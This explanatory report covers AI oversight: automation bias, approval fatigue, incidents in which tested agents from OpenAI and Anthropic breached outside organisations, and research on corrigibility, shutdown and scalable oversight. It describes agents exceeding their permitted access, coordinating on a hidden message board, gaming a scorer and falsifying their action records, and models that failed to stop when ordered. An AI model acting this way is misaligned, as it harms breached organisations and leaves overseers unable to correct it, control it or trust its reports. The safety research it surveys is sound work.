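In the programming experiment, participants spent on average 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect after finding it. Still, those who caught it also spent a larger share of the task without typing, which may mean they were reading and thinking. Measuring how much the extra time itself matters would require a randomised trial.

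Knowledge of the subject helped more than experience with AI. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the defects and beginners caught 17%, though each group had only six or seven people. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. This suggests that the best person to check an AI-written intelligence report is someone who knows about cargo manifests, even if they rarely use a chatbot.

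Supervisors can also ask a second AI system, but its opinion is independent only if it hasn't seen the first opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes a test of eight AI models on 61 published medical cases. A model's list of possible diagnoses shared at least three items with the doctor's in 65.8% of simulations before the model saw the doctor's reasoning, and in 93.5% afterwards. A doctor who shares her opinion first may therefore mistake the AI's repetition of it for independent confirmation.

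Having AI explain its answers is a popular remedy, but the results are mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that AI improved people's performance more in experiments where it explained its answers. But *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made doctors less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Both results make sense if explanations mainly make people more likely to agree with the AI, which helps when it is right and does harm when it is wrong.

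*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an AI agent's errors by checking only the finished work, so they need to supervise it while it acts. Many agents provide a log of their steps for this purpose. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues found that a log is important but doesn't solve the problem, partly because users bring their own assumptions and change their minds about what counts as correct.

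When an AI system asks for approval at every step, people get used to the requests and stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity both regard this as a core weakness. Criminals could exploit it. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks that tire supervisors out or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

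Microsoft has proposed asking people to review only the actions that are uncertain or would have a large effect. In a small test of this idea in Yan's experiment, an AI reviewer cut the number of requests from 18 to 10, but people did not block more of the extra actions. Eighteen requests in a few minutes may be too few to cause much fatigue, so the idea could work better over a full working day.

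Mistakes that people can see may keep them alert, but perhaps only briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues also gave participants tasks in which the agent's code visibly failed. In the task right after such a failure, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught only 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but they support planting known errors in a supervisor's work at irregular intervals, as airport security services do when they add images of weapons to X-ray scans. Planting errors also lets an organisation measure how many its supervisors catch, which can't be judged from how confident they are.

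Finally, supervisors need the authority to act on their doubts, which the European Union's AI Act will require for high-risk systems. None of these experiments tested the effect of that authority, because participants could reject the machine's work without annoying a commander or delaying an operation already under way. An analyst who expects to be punished for every delay may approve a target she doubts, however much time and training she has. All these remedies also assume that a supervisor who looks closely enough can recognise an error, which is less likely when the system is more capable than she is.

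## Incidents in which AI agents acted without authorization

In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers although no person had told them to attack those targets. In the most serious case, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took eight days to notice that something was wrong and another day to connect its agents to the attack. Once it knew what they were doing, it could stop them within hours.

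### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. Each agent had to attack a particular program inside an isolated environment. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. As KQED put it, the models were told to hack, but not to break into another company.

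Nearly all the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Some of the 898 tasks were impossible by mistake, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on these tasks searched for another way to pass, and some found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal service OpenAI provided for downloading software.

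| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Began leaving messages for one another during training, then reached the internet without permission | One OpenAI team saw some of this |
| 27 June | Set off a security alert | OpenAI staff traced it to the test and let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the internal service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the agents' access and restarted testing |
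| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and cut off access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI made the connection, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

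Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the attack. After the service failed in early July, staff fixed the weaknesses they had found. But the managers responsible for security incidents still didn't understand that agents were cooperating, although a team had seen the agents' messages to each other in May. About a day after testing resumed, agents were back on the internet.

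The agents' activity inside OpenAI triggered the alert on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Without the alert, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out, but it probably would have eventually, because Hugging Face's own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

The agents obtained passwords and some private data from Hugging Face and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face counted 17,613 actions by the agents, according to Dubach. It found no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets, according to MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach*.

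### How many agents took part, and why

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 agents used the new message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Others agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results could help other agents.

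Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. As far as anyone has reported, nobody at OpenAI deliberately stopped the attack.

OpenAI and the outside researchers agree that the agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI concluded that the agents wanted to find the solutions, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out the code they needed to submit as proof of success, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the code, without involving Hugging Face.

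The two motives overlap. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It gave the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records of earlier attempts for about 30%. The researchers didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, but the agents' other work supports their conclusion. Many tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained at least one false result, always a small test. This is more worrying than a search for an answer key, because people use the same kind of record to check what agents have done.

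There is little sign that the agents intended to harm anyone. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back, including one that refused to join and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. At most six agents considered alerting a person, and none did.

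OpenAI also found that training contributed to the behaviour. Some agents had earned rewards after getting around limits in their tasks, which made later agents more likely to try the same. The behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. If this explanation is right, stronger restrictions would solve only part of the problem, because training had also taught the model to look for ways around them.

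### Other incidents

Three Anthropic models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, also breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A harmful program that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 computers. Some of the tests dated back to April. Anthropic found the cases itself, disclosed them on 30 July, and then halted external tests of hacking ability. It disclosed a fourth case in September. Meta has also said that its AI systems hacked into places they should not have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

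AISI itself reported that agents took unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, after which it paused its riskiest tests. An incident at an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, appears to be one of the OpenAI cases. Inc. Russia reports that California's lawsuit against OpenAI mentions Australian government websites. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* adds that the lawsuit describes unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

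Some of OpenAI's incidents went unnoticed for much longer than the one at Hugging Face. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two new cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. The four cases involved financial, medical and government data, and the Medicare portal incident may be one of them. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) describes how Reuters revealed in September, before the company did, that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki forum.

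### Pauses and a shelved release

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, along with models derived from it. It also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

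OpenAI also began to expand its monitoring of what agents write while they reason. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI tuned its methods knowing what had happened.

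The new measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network limits and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI disclosed those incidents on 25 September, according to Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*.

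Three days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Work on the series continued, and by December AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What has happened since October

The number of known incidents has kept growing. OpenAI began publishing incidents under a new disclosure framework in September, starting with six cases (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The four cases involving financial, medical and government data followed in October. On 16 November, California sued the company, stating that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly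 or outside researchers had found.

California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose financial penalties. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Inc. Russia reports that in the same month OpenAI agreed to give METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo Research will look for signs of sabotage by the models. But it can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or trade secrets.

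On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI thought the cause might be training meant to make models resist malicious instructions, but wasn't sure.

### Failing control or faulty tests?

Stuart Russell, who announced the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, said in November that significant losses of control were already happening. He pointed out that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing systems. A United Nations scientific panel cited by Hindustan Times defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents but was able to stop them when it tried. The incident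 therefore falls well short of the stricter definition that Bengio and colleagues use, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

Another interpretation is that the incidents resulted from faulty tests. OpenAI had removed the usual safeguards, set impossible tasks and given agents far more time than its products allow. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the tendency to attack other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some preliminary experiments. This is good evidence that most customers' agents are much safer than the ones tested. But heavy use could still produce many incidents. If 10% of unprotected runs went wrong, a hundredfold drop would still leave 1,000 incidents in every million protected runs.

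Hugging Face detected and halted the trouble within about two days, but OpenAI saw signs of it in May, June and early July, and restarted the test after its first repairs. This makes it less convincing to argue that people had the trouble under control. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects the idea of out-of-control machines for a different reason. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has tested these claims.

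The two readings are compatible, since a company that repeatedly misconfigures its tests is failing to control its agents. The evidence best supports a narrower worry than Russell's. People could still switch these agents off, but they often noticed too late or didn't recognise what they were seeing. The incident on 20 September is especially strong evidence against the view that faulty tests were the whole problem, because it happened during training, after OpenAI had strengthened its controls.

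### What incident reports cannot show

A list of incidents doesn't show how often nothing went wrong. Eighty losses of control in 100,000 tests would be 1 in 1,250, while the same number in 10 million tests would be 1 in 125,000. The count also treats one agent misbehaving alone the same as 700 working together, since each case is one incident.

If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents in the Hugging Face case, no more than about 6% used the message board. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. The behaviour therefore looks unusual among all the agents launched but very common among those that had spent hours on the board, which suggests that contact with other agents mattered a great deal.

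Reports also omit incidents that nobody noticed. Wijk and colleagues found only obvious falsifications in the agents' records, but skilful ones would be harder to find. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although that model had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed. OpenAI set the dates they could study and could remove confidential details, though they say they disclosed any important removals.

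According to The Decoder, METR's proposals for fuller investigations include finding out whether an agent would have done something worse under other conditions and whether particular training caused its behaviour. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered neither question. Companies could also publish the total number of test runs alongside the number of incidents, so that outsiders could calculate a rate. Even that rate would probably be too low, because it depends partly on victims detecting the incidents. Hugging Face had people who could detect an intruder and reconstruct what it did, but a small clinic might never have known that an agent had been there.

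## Theory and experiments on controlling systems more capable than people

In the 2026 incidents, people could switch off their AI agents once they noticed what the agents were doing. Theorists ask whether that will stay true of a system that understands its off switch and can interfere with it. Experimenters study the related problem of how people can check work they couldn't have done themselves. The theory gives good reasons for care but doesn't prove that capable systems will resist their owners. Most of the encouraging experiments used small models, games, or problems whose answers the researchers already knew.

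### Why a goal can be a reason to stay on

A machine can have a reason to keep running even without a survival instinct, because it can't complete almost any task while switched off. Stuart Russell says of a robot sent for coffee that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call staying switched on an instrumentally convergent goal because it helps with many different final goals.

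Protecting the final goal is another such step. Suppose a machine's only goal is to maximise a factory's output, and its programmers want to change that goal to saving energy. The change would reduce output, so allowing it would conflict with the machine's present goal.

Words such as "want" and "prefer" are shorthand in this literature. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) says that an agent prefers one option to another if it would reliably choose the first. This defines preference purely by behaviour, so the argument about shutdown doesn't depend on whether machines have feelings.

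Critics say the argument proves less than it seems to. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a machine may have several goals, and one of them may be to respect people's wishes. Staying on could then help with one goal and harm another. A catastrophe caused by the machine would also set back many goals. To conclude that a machine would resist shutdown even if doing so caused a catastrophe, we would have to assume that it cares very little about people or anything else the catastrophe would destroy.

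Some researchers have tried to make the argument mathematical by counting goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that, in simplified models, most possible goals are better served by keeping options open, which shutdown prevents. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that we can learn little about how an agent will behave from a fact about most rearrangements of its values. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár counted only the goals that fit a system's training, but treated them all as equally likely. Thorstad replies that trained systems apply what they have learned to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never seen an albino snake before.

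This is a good objection to counting goals, because training doesn't pick them at random. But training can push a system in the wrong direction, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face attack.

### What a correctable machine would do

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the best-known definition of corrigibility. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the system repairs it or at least tells the programmers. It also preserves their ability to correct it as it changes, so any new system it builds must be corrigible too.

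An obvious way to get part of this is to reward the machine for shutting down on command. Soares and colleagues proved that the size of the reward causes trouble, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a machine expects 100 points if it keeps working and 60 if someone presses its shutdown button. It puts the chance of a press at 50%, so it expects 80 points overall. Misleading its programmers would cut that chance to 10% but reduce its score for working to 95. It would then expect 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5 points, which is more than the 80 it expects without deceiving them.

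Raising the reward to 140 points creates the opposite problem. The machine's expected score is now 120 points if it does nothing special, but 135.5 if it spends 5 points' worth of effort on raising the chance of a press to 90%. If it can't reach the button itself, it might do something harmful to make its programmers press the button.

The machine gains nothing from either trick if both outcomes are worth exactly 100 points. But the designers would have to keep the two values equal as the machine's prospects changed. A machine that is indifferent to the button also has no reason to repair it.

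Soares and colleagues expected little from penalties for deception, because a penalty gives a capable machine a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the rule doesn't count as deception. They compared such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They wanted a machine with no incentive to resist, but reported that no proposal they had examined met all their requirements. They studied the shutdown button as a small, precise version of the wider problem, not as a device anyone would literally attach to a machine.

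### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) proposed a different approach, in which the machine tries to do what a person values but isn't sure what that is. In the game, a robot considering an action has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means it tells the human its plan and lets her allow the action or switch the robot off.

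Suppose the robot estimates that the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the robot defers to a human who never makes mistakes, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the robot does best by leaving the switch alone.

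Now suppose the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, and the human makes the wrong choice one time in five. Acting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. If the robot defers, the human allows a good action 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. Deferring is therefore worth 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.4, so the robot does better by ignoring her.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Human's mistakes | Act at once | Switch off | Defer |
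|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | One in five | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 95% | None | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 95% | One in five | 8.5 | 0 | 7.4 |

The robot's reason to defer depends on both its own uncertainty and the human's good judgment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the human errs one time in five, the robot in this example stops deferring once it is more than about 89% confident that the action is good. At 95% confidence, it defers only if the human errs less than about one time in ten. Most groups in the automation bias experiments let through a larger share of errors than that.

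The flat error rate of one in five is a simplification, because in *The Off-Switch Game* the human errs less when more is at stake. Under the paper's formula, someone who wrongly blocks a +10 action one time in five would wrongly allow a −20 action only one time in seventeen. That raises the value of deferring to only about 7.5, so the confident robot still acts without deferring.

Ignoring the human is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the child switch it off. If a robot is 95% confident that an action is good, and that confidence is justified, people are better off when it acts without deferring to the human. But if the true chance is only 60%, the robot will still act and produce an average result of −2, when deferring to the same fallible human would have produced 3.2. The off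 switch is therefore least secure when the robot is confident and mistaken, which is when people most need it.

Soares and colleagues had already argued that uncertainty would not be enough. They imagined a machine that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is uncertain what provides it. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Its programmers' mistake was to make satisfaction the goal, and the machine is uncertain only about how to achieve that goal.

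Better information may not solve the problem either. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a version in which the human and the machine each know things the other doesn't. Giving either of them more information can make the machine defer more, but can also make it defer less. All of these are mathematical results about simplified agents, and nobody has shown that a present-day language model makes decisions this way.

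### The shutdown problem and incomplete preferences

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design a powerful agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved three theorems that suggest these requirements conflict. An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to keep it that way, and one that prefers a press will try to bring it about. An agent with preferences between enough outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences about the button. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to influence whether the button is pressed later, which is a problem because useful work often requires patience.

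Each theorem assumes conditions about how the agent chooses, so designers can look for a condition to break. Thornley proposes breaking completeness, the assumption that any lack of preference between two options disappears as soon as one of them gets slightly better. His ice cream example shows how this can fail. Someone may prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint, yet have no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint.

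Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between possible "lives" of the same length. Between two one-hour lives, an agent would prefer the one in which it does more of its work. It would have no preference between a one-hour life and a two-hour life, however good or bad either is. According to Thornley, such an agent won't give up anything to change when it shuts down. He compares it to a person who is certain she can't affect her chance of dying at any moment, and who therefore still has reasons to work well but none to protect herself.

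This could work even if training gives the agent bad goals. Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. It would prefer an hour that produces more paperclips to one that produces fewer, but it wouldn't resist shutdown to gain a second hour. He offers the idea as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to make agents that do what people want or that dislike resisting shutdown. He expects this to be easier to train because the agent doesn't have to learn complicated human values.

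To train an agent to have no preference between shorter and longer lives, developers would place it in the same situation repeatedly and reduce its reward if it kept choosing lives of the same length. The agent would have no memory of its earlier choices, so it couldn't alternate between short and long lives. It would have to choose at random, and Thornley counts reliable random choice as a lack of preference.

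One objection is that other people could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences. A trader might lead it through a series of swaps until it had paid for something it could have had for free. To protect itself, the agent might then complete its preferences, and so acquire a preference about shutdown. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid exploitation by making a plan and sticking to it. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports this answer with theorems about a decision rule that protects such agents. But if the plan assumes that nobody presses the shutdown button, the agent might resist its operators in order to carry it out.

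A more practical objection is that Thornley's training method makes agents less effective. Thorstad describes an experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who used the method on agents that collect coins in a small grid of squares. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever length of game they chose. But they chose almost evenly between short and long games, even though they could collect more in long ones. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one 100, an agent that picks each half the time averages 50.5, while an ordinary agent extends the game and collects 100. Thorstad argues that this loss can grow without limit.

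The loss matters less if people decide how long the agent runs, and more if the machine has to look after itself. A delivery robot with no preference about how long it runs might not recharge its battery unless its designers separately made sure that it would. The grid is also a toy setting, so results there don't show that the method works on a large language model. One commenter on an online version of the proposal, also called *The shutdown problem*, doubted that training could instil such preferences and guessed that any absolute rule of this kind would cripple an agent.

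Thorstad also questions whether the theorems describe the situation people fear, because they concern an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. He compares the agent with his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An urgent request to shut down also gives a machine evidence that carrying on may be disastrous. Thornley's theorems don't rule out a machine that responds to such evidence, but they show that designers can't take that response for granted.

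### Whether current models stop when told

Experiments on today's models give some evidence of disobedience but little of a drive to survive. Thorstad describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the models that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 still answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs.

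The researchers had told the models to finish the problems, and stopping would not have prevented any harm, so the models may have misjudged which instruction mattered more. Researchers at Google DeepMind later told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. Thorstad reasonably concludes that this is weak evidence about catastrophes. It is still worrying if a shutdown order works only when carefully worded, because people may not word it carefully in an emergency.

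Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, ran a much larger test in *ShutdownMod* (2026). They took recorded sessions of programming and other computer work, inserted an order to stop, and asked a model to continue from there. The order had six versions, from a plain request to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget. The agent could check whether the order carried the digital signature of its trusted operator. They ran 63,000 of these tests on seven models.

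The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 1.4% on recordings of real developers at work, and 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench. The table shows the Terminal-Bench results, as well as what happened when Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and when they hid a false order to stop in a file or database the agent was reading. In that last test, the right response was to keep working.

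| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Wrongly obeyed a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

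Without a signature check, the models that most readily obeyed genuine orders to stop also tended to obey false ones. Obedience alone is therefore a poor goal, since a stranger who can slip a sentence into a file could halt a company's agents. With the check available, failures to stop became less frequent in six of the seven models. Part of the shutdown problem is proving who gave an order, an ordinary security problem that engineers already know a lot about.

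The check didn't solve everything. On the developers' recordings, about 61% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the order was genuine. In one test, Kimi K3 verified an order and then asked to postpone the shutdown because it had finished a repair but not submitted it. It also treated a budget warning as a reason to hurry, although the message told it to stop. The reasons the models wrote down may not be what caused the behaviour. On the first set of programming tasks, the models gave no reason for about half of the failures.

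"Failed to stop" includes cases where a model asked for a delay, refused, or simply issued the next command. The term doesn't imply that the model disabled a switch or deceived anyone. In the tests on the two sets of tasks, the commands didn't run. The results are therefore better evidence of carelessness about instructions than of the deliberate resistance in Soares and colleagues' theory. They are still useful, because a careless agent can also do harm after someone has told it to stop.

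### Letting two AI systems argue

An off switch helps only if people can tell when to use it. Debate is a method of scalable oversight meant to help a judge who knows less than the systems she is judging. It works like this:

1. The judge asks a question that has two possible answers.
2. Each of two copies of a capable model argues for a different answer.
3. They take turns presenting evidence and attacking each other's claims.
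4. The judge picks a winner.
5. In training, the winning copy earns a reward, so the model learns to argue in ways that convince the judge.

Debate rests on the hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend. A judge who couldn't find an error in a long proof might recognise it once an opponent points to the faulty line. The method fails if a skilled debater can make a false answer sound better than a true one, or if the opponent also misses the error.

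*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test that used questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. When weaker AI models were the judges, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. More persuasive debaters also led judges to more correct answers, which is encouraging because the opposite result would have been a serious problem for the method.

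The judges knew less than the debaters mainly because the researchers had hidden the story from them. A person who can't follow an advanced system's reasoning has a harder problem, because showing her the whole text wouldn't help. Debaters can also settle many disputes about a story by quoting a sentence from it, but no quotation can settle whether a new AI system will remain honest for years.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

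Weak-to-strong training addresses the problem of how people could teach a system that already knows more than they do. Burns and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by using a small model in place of the human. They trained the small model on questions with correct answers, then had it answer new questions, on which it made many mistakes. They trained a much stronger model on those answers and compared it with a copy trained on correct ones.

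The researchers measured success by how much of the gap between teacher and student the training recovered. Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right and the strong model gets 90% after training on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% after training by the weak teacher, it has recovered half the gap. When a model of about GPT-2's ability taught GPT-4 on language tasks, simple training recovered roughly half. A version that reinforced the student's own confident answers recovered nearly 80%. The results were much worse when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer.

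A student can outperform its teacher because it may already understand the task and needs the labels only to learn which task is meant. This explanation suggests that the method will fail when a teacher repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake, because a capable student may learn the mistake as part of the task. For example, human supervisors who always reward convincing excuses could teach a system to make them.

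These experiments are an analogy for the future problem. GPT-4 had already learned much of what it needed from human writing about the kinds of questions it faced. People may not have written down answers to questions that only a superhuman system can solve.

### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimated how quickly oversight gets harder as the overseen system becomes more capable. The paper treats oversight as a contest and gives each side an Elo score, the rating used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of the points. It used four games: Debate, the party game Mafia, Wargames, and Backdoor Code, which concerns hidden flaws in computer programs.

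When a system was 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The chances fell further for stronger systems. These results show that success can depend heavily on the task, so a good result in Debate is not enough to show that the same overseer could find a hidden flaw in a program. The games are toy settings, and the percentages don't predict how often people will catch a real system.

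The estimates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks a stronger one still. Smaller steps make each check easier, but more steps mean more checks that can fail. If each of five checks had a 90% chance of success and they were independent, all five would succeed about 59% of the time. Engels calculated the number of steps that gives the highest chance of overall success, but that chance can still be low.

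### AI systems that do alignment research

By 2026 researchers were testing whether AI could find ways to make other AI safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe an Anthropic project in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks.

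Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, and tried it on a small open-weight model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result on several public tests, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. A method scored zero if it failed to improve the score on even one of the tests, and the program rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

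The agents found methods that reduced all ten kinds of behaviour. The leading methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen, and the methods the researchers chose for further study worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results make it less likely that the agents had only found ways to raise particular scores. But the target models were small, with roughly two to seven billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), and a method that corrects them may not work on a frontier model.

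Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten problems. In all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. The people had up to eight hours to write down an idea but no chance to test and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so their real advantage may be that they can try many ideas.

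In another test, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. It raised that version's alignment score to 65% in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. This is closer to the real problem because a weaker system was improving a stronger one. However, the two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. The alignment scores also came from an automated audit of the same ten behaviours, so they are weak evidence about other behaviours.

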